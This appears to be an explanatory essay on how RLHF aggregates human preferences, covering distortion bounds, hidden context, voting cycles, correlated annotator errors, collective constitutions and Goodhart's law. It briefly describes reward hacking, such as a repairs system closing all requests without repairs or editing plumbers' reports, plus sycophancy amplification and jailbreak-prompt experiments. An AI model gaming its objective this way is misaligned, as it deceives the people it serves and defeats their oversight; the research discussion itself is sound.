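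People's inconsistency can also provide a little information about how much they care, if they pick the better answer more reliably when the difference is larger. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this information can help. They assume that every answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the score gap replaced by s times the difference between the two answers' utilities.

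The number s measures how sharply choices respond to utility. With s = 5, a person picks the better answer 62 percent of the time when the difference in utility is 0.1, and 99 percent of the time when it is 1. The second difference is ten times as large, but the margin above 50 percent is only about four times as large (49 points against 12), so strong preferences count for too little.

In a case adapted from the paper's proof, about 20 percent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The other 80 percent get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. With s = 5, the two groups' preferences cancel, so in the data each answer in any pair is chosen half the time. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can identify the special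 answer better than guessing would.

A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least roughly s/2, which is about 2.5 when s = 5. For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, distortion grows at least in proportion to s and no faster than s squared. The same bounds apply to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by a Bradley-Terry fit to users' choices. In an unfavourable case, another chatbot on the list could have several times the average utility of the top one.

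The penalty can make RLHF much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in s. Suppose 97 percent of people get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.2 from A and 0 from B, while the other 3 percent get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Suppose also that almost every comparison is between C and one of the other answers. With s = 5, B beats C 3.6 percent of the time, because the 3 percent strongly prefer it, and A beats C 3.2 percent of the time, so B gets a higher score than A. C scores highest, but if the starting model almost never produces it, the penalty keeps it rare, and the result depends on how A and B score. Training then favors B, whose average utility is 0.03, over A, whose average utility is 0.19.

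These are worst cases, not estimates of what happens in a typical product. The exponential result also requires that the answers people compared differ greatly from the answers the starting model usually gives. InstructGPT's annotators mostly judged the starting model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be with that kind of data. Still, the worst cases show that a high score from many people doesn't guarantee a high average benefit.

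One remedy is to ask better questions. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three answers, can reveal the mixture of preferences in a population under certain structural assumptions. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care. Developers could also ask people to rate answers, because fitting scores to honest ratings by least squares recovers their average. But people in the PRISM dataset gave very different ratings to the same greeting, and a person who cares about the outcome has a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that a system that caters to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

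A developer who could measure everyone's utility perfectly would still have to decide how to combine the measurements. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first answer, which scores higher if utilities are multiplied instead of averaged.

### Hidden context

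In the Pell Grant example, the missing information is the student's family income. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input. It includes the annotator's identity, mood and instructions. The reward model has to give one score for all these circumstances, so it averages over them as a Borda count does.

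The researchers tested this with a public dataset from Anthropic. In half the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained one standard reward model on each half and a third on all the comparisons, without labeling which half each came from. They then showed the models pairs of answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other complied with the request. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

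Two further reward models predicted a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. An answer rated highly in some comparisons and poorly in others gets a wide spread. Developers can use the average score or a more cautious score near the bottom of the spread (the researchers used the 1st percentile).

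| Reward model | Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (bell curve), average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Distributional (bell curve), cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional (fixed levels), average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
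| Distributional (fixed levels), cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness model rarely preferred the harmful answer, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both halves of the data was a compromise. It preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, because that answer's helpfulness outweighed its harm. Annotators judging harmlessness had no way to say that their objection should override an answer's usefulness. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot trained on them would comply with such prompts.

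The distributional models could at least detect the mixture. In the bell-curve version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Detection alone didn't improve safety. With the average score, both distributional models scored harmful answers higher slightly more often than the standard model did. The cautious score did improve safety, by lowering the score of any answer that people disagree about. That works well for instructions on cutting down a stop sign, one of the researchers' examples, but it would also lower the score of the Pell Grant information, because students disagree about that too.

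When developers know which instructions produced which comparisons, they can keep the two sets separate and decide how harmlessness should limit helpfulness. The distributional method is more useful when nobody recorded the difference, such as when annotators interpret "helpful" differently.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Sometimes no single ranking can represent what most people think. Maura-Rivero's team gives an example with three people. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green first, then red, then blue. Carla ranks blue first, then green, then red. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Voting theorists call this a *Condorcet cycle*.

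In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show why scores can't reproduce such a cycle. To match a two-thirds majority, the preferred option has to score ln 2, or about 0.69, more than the other. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to about 2.1, but red − blue, blue − green and green − red add up to zero whatever the scores are. The best fit gives all three colours the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split on every pair. In practice, chance variation in training will put one colour slightly ahead, and optimisation may then favour it heavily.

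A better reward model doesn't remove the problem. A model that can't tell two answers apart must give them the same score, which may hide a cycle. Drawing finer distinctions helps the model fit individual comparisons, but finer distinctions also reveal more cycles. In tests on three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the best overall fit at an intermediate level of detail. They also cite a proof that, under a general model of preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. A cycle matters more if it involves the best answers than if it involves only poor ones that nobody would use.

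Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities for choosing among the answers. It is defined so that an answer drawn from it does at least as well as one drawn from any other lottery when the population compares the two. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it, so it picks blue in the five-person example. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it picks each colour a third of the time.

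*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the assistant against rival versions of itself until no rival's answers would win more than half the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that the ideal version reaches the minimum distortion of roughly s/2, even when developers limit how far it can move from the starting model. Measured against other models within that limit, it avoids the exponential losses that can occur with RLHF.

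A maximal lottery doesn't recover information missing from the comparisons. In the 60 to 40 example, A wins the majority vote, so the lottery always chooses A and leaves users 0.3 worse off on average. It would omit the Pell Grant information for the same reason. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of an answer can affect the lottery, although exact copies don't. A user may also object to receiving one of several conflicting answers by chance, even if the probabilities fairly reflect the population's views.

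### How a score can reverse a unanimous preference

Under the ideal conditions of the Borda theorem, the combined score always preserves a unanimous preference. If every annotator ranks A above B, then every annotator who prefers B to some third answer also prefers A to it, so A has a higher average win rate. Halpern and colleagues recount a 2024 theorem by Ge and others showing that this guarantee can fail when the reward model has limited capacity.

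The theorem concerns *linear* reward models, which describe each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and score it by a weighted sum of them. One way to build such a model is to take the features from a language model and fit only the weights. Ge and colleagues considered the case where every annotator has compared every pair of answers. They proved that for Bradley-Terry fitting and many similar procedures, there is some set of answers and some population for which the fitted scores reverse a unanimous preference.

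Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example of how this can happen with only one annotator. This version of the example uses made-up features. Suppose the annotator gives half a point for each unit of relevance and one point for each unit of tact.

| Answer | Relevance | Tact | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
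| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The annotator prefers C to B, but only slightly. Suppose the squares of the fitted weights must also add up to 1, which limits their total size. A differs greatly in relevance from both B and C, so putting weight on relevance makes two of the three recorded choices much more probable. Weight on tact helps mainly with the choice between B and C, whose features hardly differ. In the best fit, relevance has a weight of almost 1 and tact has a weight of less than 0.1. C then scores about −0.09 and B scores 0, which reverses the annotator's preference.

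If nothing limited the size of the weights, making them larger would solve the problem for a single annotator. But disagreement among several annotators can limit the weights in a similar way. When some people prefer A to D and others prefer D to A, a large gap between the two answers' scores fits one group well but the other very badly, so fitting keeps the gap small. Disagreement about some answers can therefore keep the weights so small that the score ranks a slightly better answer below a slightly worse one, even when everyone agrees which of those two is better.

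A more flexible reward model would handle this example, but flexibility alone provides no guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a reward model can still contradict a preference all annotators share when its scores are polynomials of any fixed degree, or when it is a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their examples need only three annotators, who agree about a single pair of answers. The number of answers grows with the model's capacity, with the polynomial construction using 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

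Bradley-Terry fitting of a linear reward model can be made to preserve every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between features evenly and all the differences have equal length. Developers could get closer to these conditions by rescaling large differences and giving rare kinds of comparison more weight. The proof assumes perfectly even coverage, which no real dataset has. Even with such coverage, the fitted model can still contradict a majority preference.

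A similar failure occurs in real preference data. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each group, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. The researchers used a standard program to turn each statement into 768 features, then fitted linear scores to 500 groups at a time. Bradley-Terry fitting reversed 2.2 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 percent of the other majority preferences. A method that directly penalises such reversals cut these figures to 0.4 and 1.7 percent, so most of the reversals came from the fitting procedure, not the features. The researchers counted reversals among the same preferences they had used for fitting, so their results don't show how either method would do on new statements. Developers also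 commonly train the features along with the weights, so these rates are weak evidence about the reward models behind commercial chatbots.

### Choosing the rule openly

In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. Developers who use Bradley-Terry fitting have already chosen a voting rule. Knowing what that rule does helps them decide, for example, whether a bare majority should prevail over a compromise that nobody strongly dislikes.

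The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have every property on a short list of reasonable ones, so choosing a rule means giving up at least one of them. Choosing the rule openly also doesn't settle who gets to vote. If the college company replaced Borda with any other rule but still asked mostly wealthy customers, the students who need the grant would still be a small minority of the voters.

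For some questions, developers don't have to choose one answer for everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that fit separate reward models to different groups, or adapt one model to each user. A chatbot that knew students' family incomes could mention the Pell Grant to those who need it. The survey warns that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also doesn't help with decisions that affect other people, such as whether to tell a user how to cut down a stop sign.

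## Why agreement among people does not make the target safe

Most faults in combined scores come from disagreement among annotators. When everyone prefers the same answer, the choice of voting rule hardly matters, and the score ranks that answer first unless a limited reward model reverses the preference. But agreement doesn't show that the objective is safe, because annotators can agree only about the answers they have seen, and the objective will also score actions that nobody has compared.

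Imagine an AI system that handles repair requests for a landlord. Thirty tenants have reported leaks, and there are enough plumbers to fix ten this week. Annotators all rank fixing ten leaks first, fixing only the four worst second, and only sending every tenant an acknowledgement last. One annotator chooses this order because tenants should have dry flats, and another because the landlord should have a short queue. These two would disagree about closing all thirty requests without sending a plumber.

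People who share a reason can still disagree about a new case. Two annotators who both want to keep flats dry may differ on whether to spend next year's roofing budget on extra plumbers. The comparison data records only that the annotators agreed about three responses, not why they agreed or what they would want in a situation they haven't seen.

### When a crowd is right more often than its members

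The main argument for trusting agreement comes from a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct whatever they decide. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Their errors are also independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Under these conditions, as an odd-numbered group grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches 1.

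If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60 percent of the time, about 61 of them will be right on average, and the number typically varies by about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer people vote correctly, which happens about 2 percent of the time, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, combining votes makes errors more likely. If each of the 101 is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time.

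Voters who never meet can still make correlated errors, because the same thing can mislead them all. The encyclopedia's examples of such common causes include shared evidence, shared concepts and a hot room. RLHF annotators see the same answers, follow the same instructions and often work under similar time pressure. OpenAI also screened InstructGPT's contractors for agreement with its researchers, which probably made the contractors' judgments more alike.

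Suppose a shared illusion misleads everyone on one question in five. Each person has a 20 percent chance of being right on those questions and a 70 percent chance on the rest. Each person is still right 60 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6), but large majorities do much worse than before.

| People voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared illusion |
|---|---|---|
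| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 80% |

The illusion barely affects the overall results with 11 people, but with 101 it lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points, and no crowd of any size can do better than 80 percent. Bigger crowds do worse on the misleading questions, where one person is right 20 percent of the time and a majority of 11 is right only about 1 percent of the time. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the accuracy of a very large group approaches the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

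A reward model trained on people's choices learns the errors they share. If 80 percent of annotators choose the wrong answer over the right one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the wrong answer a reward that is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. Hiring a thousand more annotators would reduce the random error in estimating this gap, but it wouldn't shrink the gap itself, which comes from an error the annotators share.

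*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared error in a panel of nine AI models used as graders, each right about 68 percent of the time. A Condorcet-style calculation, which assumes independent errors, predicted that the majority would be right about 94 percent of the time, but it was right only 72 percent of the time. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

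A standard formula explains the paper's title. If every pair among n voters has an error correlation of ρ, the average of their votes is as variable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The nine judges had an average correlation of about 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand judges with this correlation would still be worth fewer than three. The three language models in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which made trading calls on the same shares on the same days, had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, about the same as one model alone.

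Language models probably resemble one another more than people do, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to human annotators. The data needed to measure shared mistakes among people is often missing. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that the PRISM dataset assigns one participant to each conversation, and that HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying who gave them. Neither dataset can be used to check whether two people would have made the same mistake. MultiPref has two expert verdicts on each of 10,461 comparisons, and the experts disagreed about half the time, which would not have been visible with only one verdict per comparison.

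People share fewer errors when they have different evidence or use different methods. Discussion can help by spreading what each person knows, though it also makes their final judgments more alike. When a simulated robot hand only seemed to grasp an object, adding a second camera would have helped more than adding a thousand viewers.

### Two objectives that match every recorded judgment

The annotators in the repairs example were right that fixing ten leaks is better than fixing four. But their comparisons fit two very different objectives, the number of leaks fixed and the number of requests that leave the queue.

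| Response | Leaks fixed | Requests leaving the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Fix ten leaks | 10 | 10 |
| Fix the four worst leaks | 4 | 4 |
| Send acknowledgements only | 0 | 0 |
| Close all thirty requests without repairs | 0 | 30 |

The annotators compared only the first three responses, for which the two objectives give identical scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each recorded choice therefore has the same probability under either objective, and no number of further comparisons of these three responses would favour one over the other. The objectives differ on the fourth response, which is to close requests without repairs. A system that maximises leaks fixed has no reason to choose it, but a system that maximises departures from the queue will.

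Showing annotators the fourth response would settle the matter if they all ranked it last, but other wrong objectives would still fit their rankings. For example, "leaks fixed" and "leaks that plumbers report as fixed" give all four responses the same score, and differ only if the system can edit the plumbers' reports. Developers can rule out wrong objectives one by one in this way, but only if someone thinks of the relevant action before the system takes it.

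*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons between sequences of actions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as uncertainty about the overall level of the scores. It becomes dangerous when the reward functions that fit the data differ on which available action is best.

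Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts comparisons held back from training. Both repairs objectives would pass this test equally well, because the held-back comparisons would involve the same kinds of response as the training comparisons. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model can do well on held-back comparisons yet fail systematically for a minority of raters or a particular group of prompts. It also warns that a newly trained model may find styles or loopholes that were rare in the comparison data, where the reward model can only extrapolate.

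### Why simplicity does not settle what people want

Having a learning system prefer the simplest objective that fits, a principle often called Occam's razor, could easily backfire in the repairs example, because software can count open requests far more simply than it can tell whether flats are dry. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that simplicity is not enough to identify what an irrational person wants, even if the observer knows what that person would do in every possible situation.

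Someone plays a game of chess and loses. The person may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. To tell which, we have to know something about the player's ability as well as the moves. Armstrong and Mindermann represent this with a *planner* p, which turns a reward function R into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The planner p is whatever turns a person's reward function R into their behaviour π, including their skill, biases and forgetfulness. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R. Some planner can connect any reward function to any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and still produce π. Observation alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. If an agent tries to help on this basis, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

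Armstrong and Mindermann then asked whether simplicity could single out the right pair. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Now take a sensible explanation (p, R) and replace R with its exact opposite, −R. Replace p with a planner −p that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives before planning. The two reversals cancel:

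−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The program for the reversed explanation is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants to win from one who wants to lose and is very bad at losing. Some useless explanations are also close to the simplest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway, and in another, their only goal is to do exactly what they do, so they always succeed.

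These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the useless ones. A sensible explanation has to specify many details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgments of what counts as rational vary between cultures, and even one person's judgments change. Armstrong and Mindermann also take the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality as evidence that none exists.

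The paper leaves open the possibility that people can know what others want. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. RLHF makes such an assumption too, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats the answer that people choose more often as the better one. This rules out the reversed reward function. The assumption is usually sensible, but the comparisons can't confirm it, and it is wrong on questions where most people share an illusion.

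### Whether anything can outrank universal agreement

Talk of error assumes that there is something for people to be wrong about. A critic may deny this, arguing that if everyone approves of what a system does, no higher authority can call the result a mistake. The jury theorem is open to the same kind of objection, because it needs an answer that is correct independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that matters of taste may have no such answer, and that philosophers dispute whether moral questions do.

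We can recognize many mistakes without appealing to a higher authority, however. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond he wants. If everyone on Earth made the same guess, the diamond would still be in box B. The person in the earlier example who trusts a chatbot's advice to sleep off a dangerous headache makes the same kind of mistake.

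Such cases support the *informed-preference view* that a system should do what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Yudkowsky takes this much further with humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. It also takes account of how people would develop by growing up together. The AI would predict this wish and act on it only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

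Coherence in this sense depends on how strong and settled a preference is, as well as on how many people hold it. A weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and settled one held by 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the predictions became too uncertain, the AI would stop and call a programmer, or shut down. Yudkowsky wrote that some of the problems might be impossible or badly defined, and that the whole idea might not survive the following year.

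In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) raises a difficulty for any informed-preference view. He explains that the philosopher David Hume held that a fully informed and rational person can have any goal, including harming others. Yudkowsky's answer is to include people's wishes about what kind of person to become. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to grow out of hating anyone, the extrapolation excludes his wish to kill Steve. That doesn't help with someone who is content to hate. The programmers also have to choose how the extrapolation starts, and Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different results.

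*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences aren't the right target even when people are well informed. People form preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change. Someone who has lived for years in deprivation may come to want less, and someone who takes up an art may come to love it. Neither change has to involve learning a fact, so asking what the person would want with more information doesn't settle which preferences the AI should serve.

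Economics offers a formal argument on the other side. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that agreement among everyone, together with some assumptions about rationality, determines the form of a collective objective. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and the AI's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a numerical utility can represent each of them. It also assumes that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The AI's utility for an outcome x then has to be a weighted sum of theirs, with fixed weights:

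U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people's values fit into a single utility function. They also point out that the preferences in this theorem most naturally concern each person's own welfare, while feedback often measures something else. In their example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The developers can add up the answers to learn how much users would enjoy the model, but not whether copying the stories is acceptable, and the copyright holders may reasonably want a veto.

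Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for instance, admits when it doesn't know what the user wants, doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer, and refuses to harm other people. They argue that RLHF already works partly like this, since annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally like to receive it. The judgments are then evidence about a standard, though shared error and ambiguity can still affect that evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society still has to work out what a good assistant is, and that learning a single score from preferences can be appropriate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

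The *procedural view* gives agreement a larger role. Gabriel argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't persuade everyone else of it, so building it into powerful AI would mean imposing it on them. He thinks it's better to ask how to choose principles fairly when people will go on disagreeing. One possibility is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. For example, students who didn't know their family's income would probably want a college-advice chatbot to mention the Pell Grant.

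On this view, the right kind of agreement can make a target legitimate, but matching clicks from annotators are not enough. Gabriel requires principles that draw on many cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they have seen the principles in practice. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that consensus has real value only when it comes from deep and inclusive discussion. Annotators usually judge alone and never see what the trained system does. Waiting to see whether people still approve is also a poor safeguard against irreversible actions, which were Wiener's main concern.

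### Asking the public for principles

If matching clicks reveal too little, developers can ask people to agree on written principles. A principle such as "be fair" is closer to a reason than a click is, and it applies to cases nobody has seen. But people can agree on the words but mean different things by them. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about how to interpret them. Some people think fairness concerns only whether a system's procedures are biased, while others think it also concerns who gains and who loses.

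*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or meaningless, which left 275.

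The researchers selected principles using a measure called *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 70 percent in the other scores 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. One with 87 percent support in both scores about 0.76. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have qualified. The researchers chose this cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

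*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns. With two groups, a principle that 5 percent of each group strongly opposes can still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

The researchers then reworded the statements for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The new version ranks answers without requiring any of them to be respectful, so it has the same limitation as an ordinary comparison. The team also merged similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight. (Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times.)

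About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

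On political questions, the public model's answers matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often. A representative group of people had asked for impartiality, and the resulting model reflected people's views less closely. That isn't necessarily a failure, since people may reasonably want an assistant that doesn't share their politics.

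The experiment didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The public constitution includes principles favoring the friendliest response and the most objective one, but participants never voted on what the model should do when an honest answer is unwelcome.

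OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company started from individual answers and worked back to principles. It surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third were in the United States, and all could read English. The survey concerned the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, but didn't review the Spec itself. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

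People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure depends on one model's reading of the document. OpenAI notes that readers can interpret some rules in several ways, such as the rule that the assistant should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". The company also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation.

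The team used two methods to find views that participants shared and turn them into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model suggested new wording, and the team kept suggestions that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

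OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a brief news report, lists guidance on political content among the updates. The reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as political persuasion aimed at individuals on a mass scale. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

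The company could still ask them that question. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document, with a process for changing individual rules in response to public feedback and experience. A written rule is easier to correct than a reward model's score because people can read the rule and object to it. But they still have to notice its effects in practice, and a model trained on the rule may meet situations that neither the participants nor the reviewers considered.

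## How optimisation enlarges an error in the score

A reward model can overrate a few strange answers without doing much harm if the assistant rarely gives them. But training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake, so an error that affected few of the starting model's answers can end up affecting most of the trained model's.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people make it a target. It takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with height and basketball:

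- **Regressional:** choosing a high value of the proxy also selects for the proxy's error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6 feet 3 inches.
- **Extremal:** at extreme values, the proxy and the goal may no longer be related as they usually are. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
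- **Causal:** someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

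### How training reweights the starting model's answers

RLHF normally maximises the average of r(answer) − β × ln(new probability / starting probability), the reward minus the penalty for leaving the starting model. Suppose training moves a little probability from one answer to another. At the best solution no such move helps, which requires this expression to have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

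new probability = starting probability × exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

where Z is the starting model's average of exp(r/β), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing k for 1/β makes the effect easier to see: training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(k × reward), then rescales. A larger k means more optimisation pressure.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out when an unwanted trait spreads. (They use the letter β for what is called k here.) Give each answer a value g, which is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's share before training is the starting model's average of g. Its share afterwards is the starting model's average of g × exp(kr), divided by Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

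new share − old share = [average of g × exp(kr) − (average of g) × (average of exp(kr))] / Z

The expression in square brackets is the *covariance* of g and exp(kr), which is positive when the two tend to be high together. A trait therefore spreads exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(kr) among the starting model's answers, regardless of why the reward is high.

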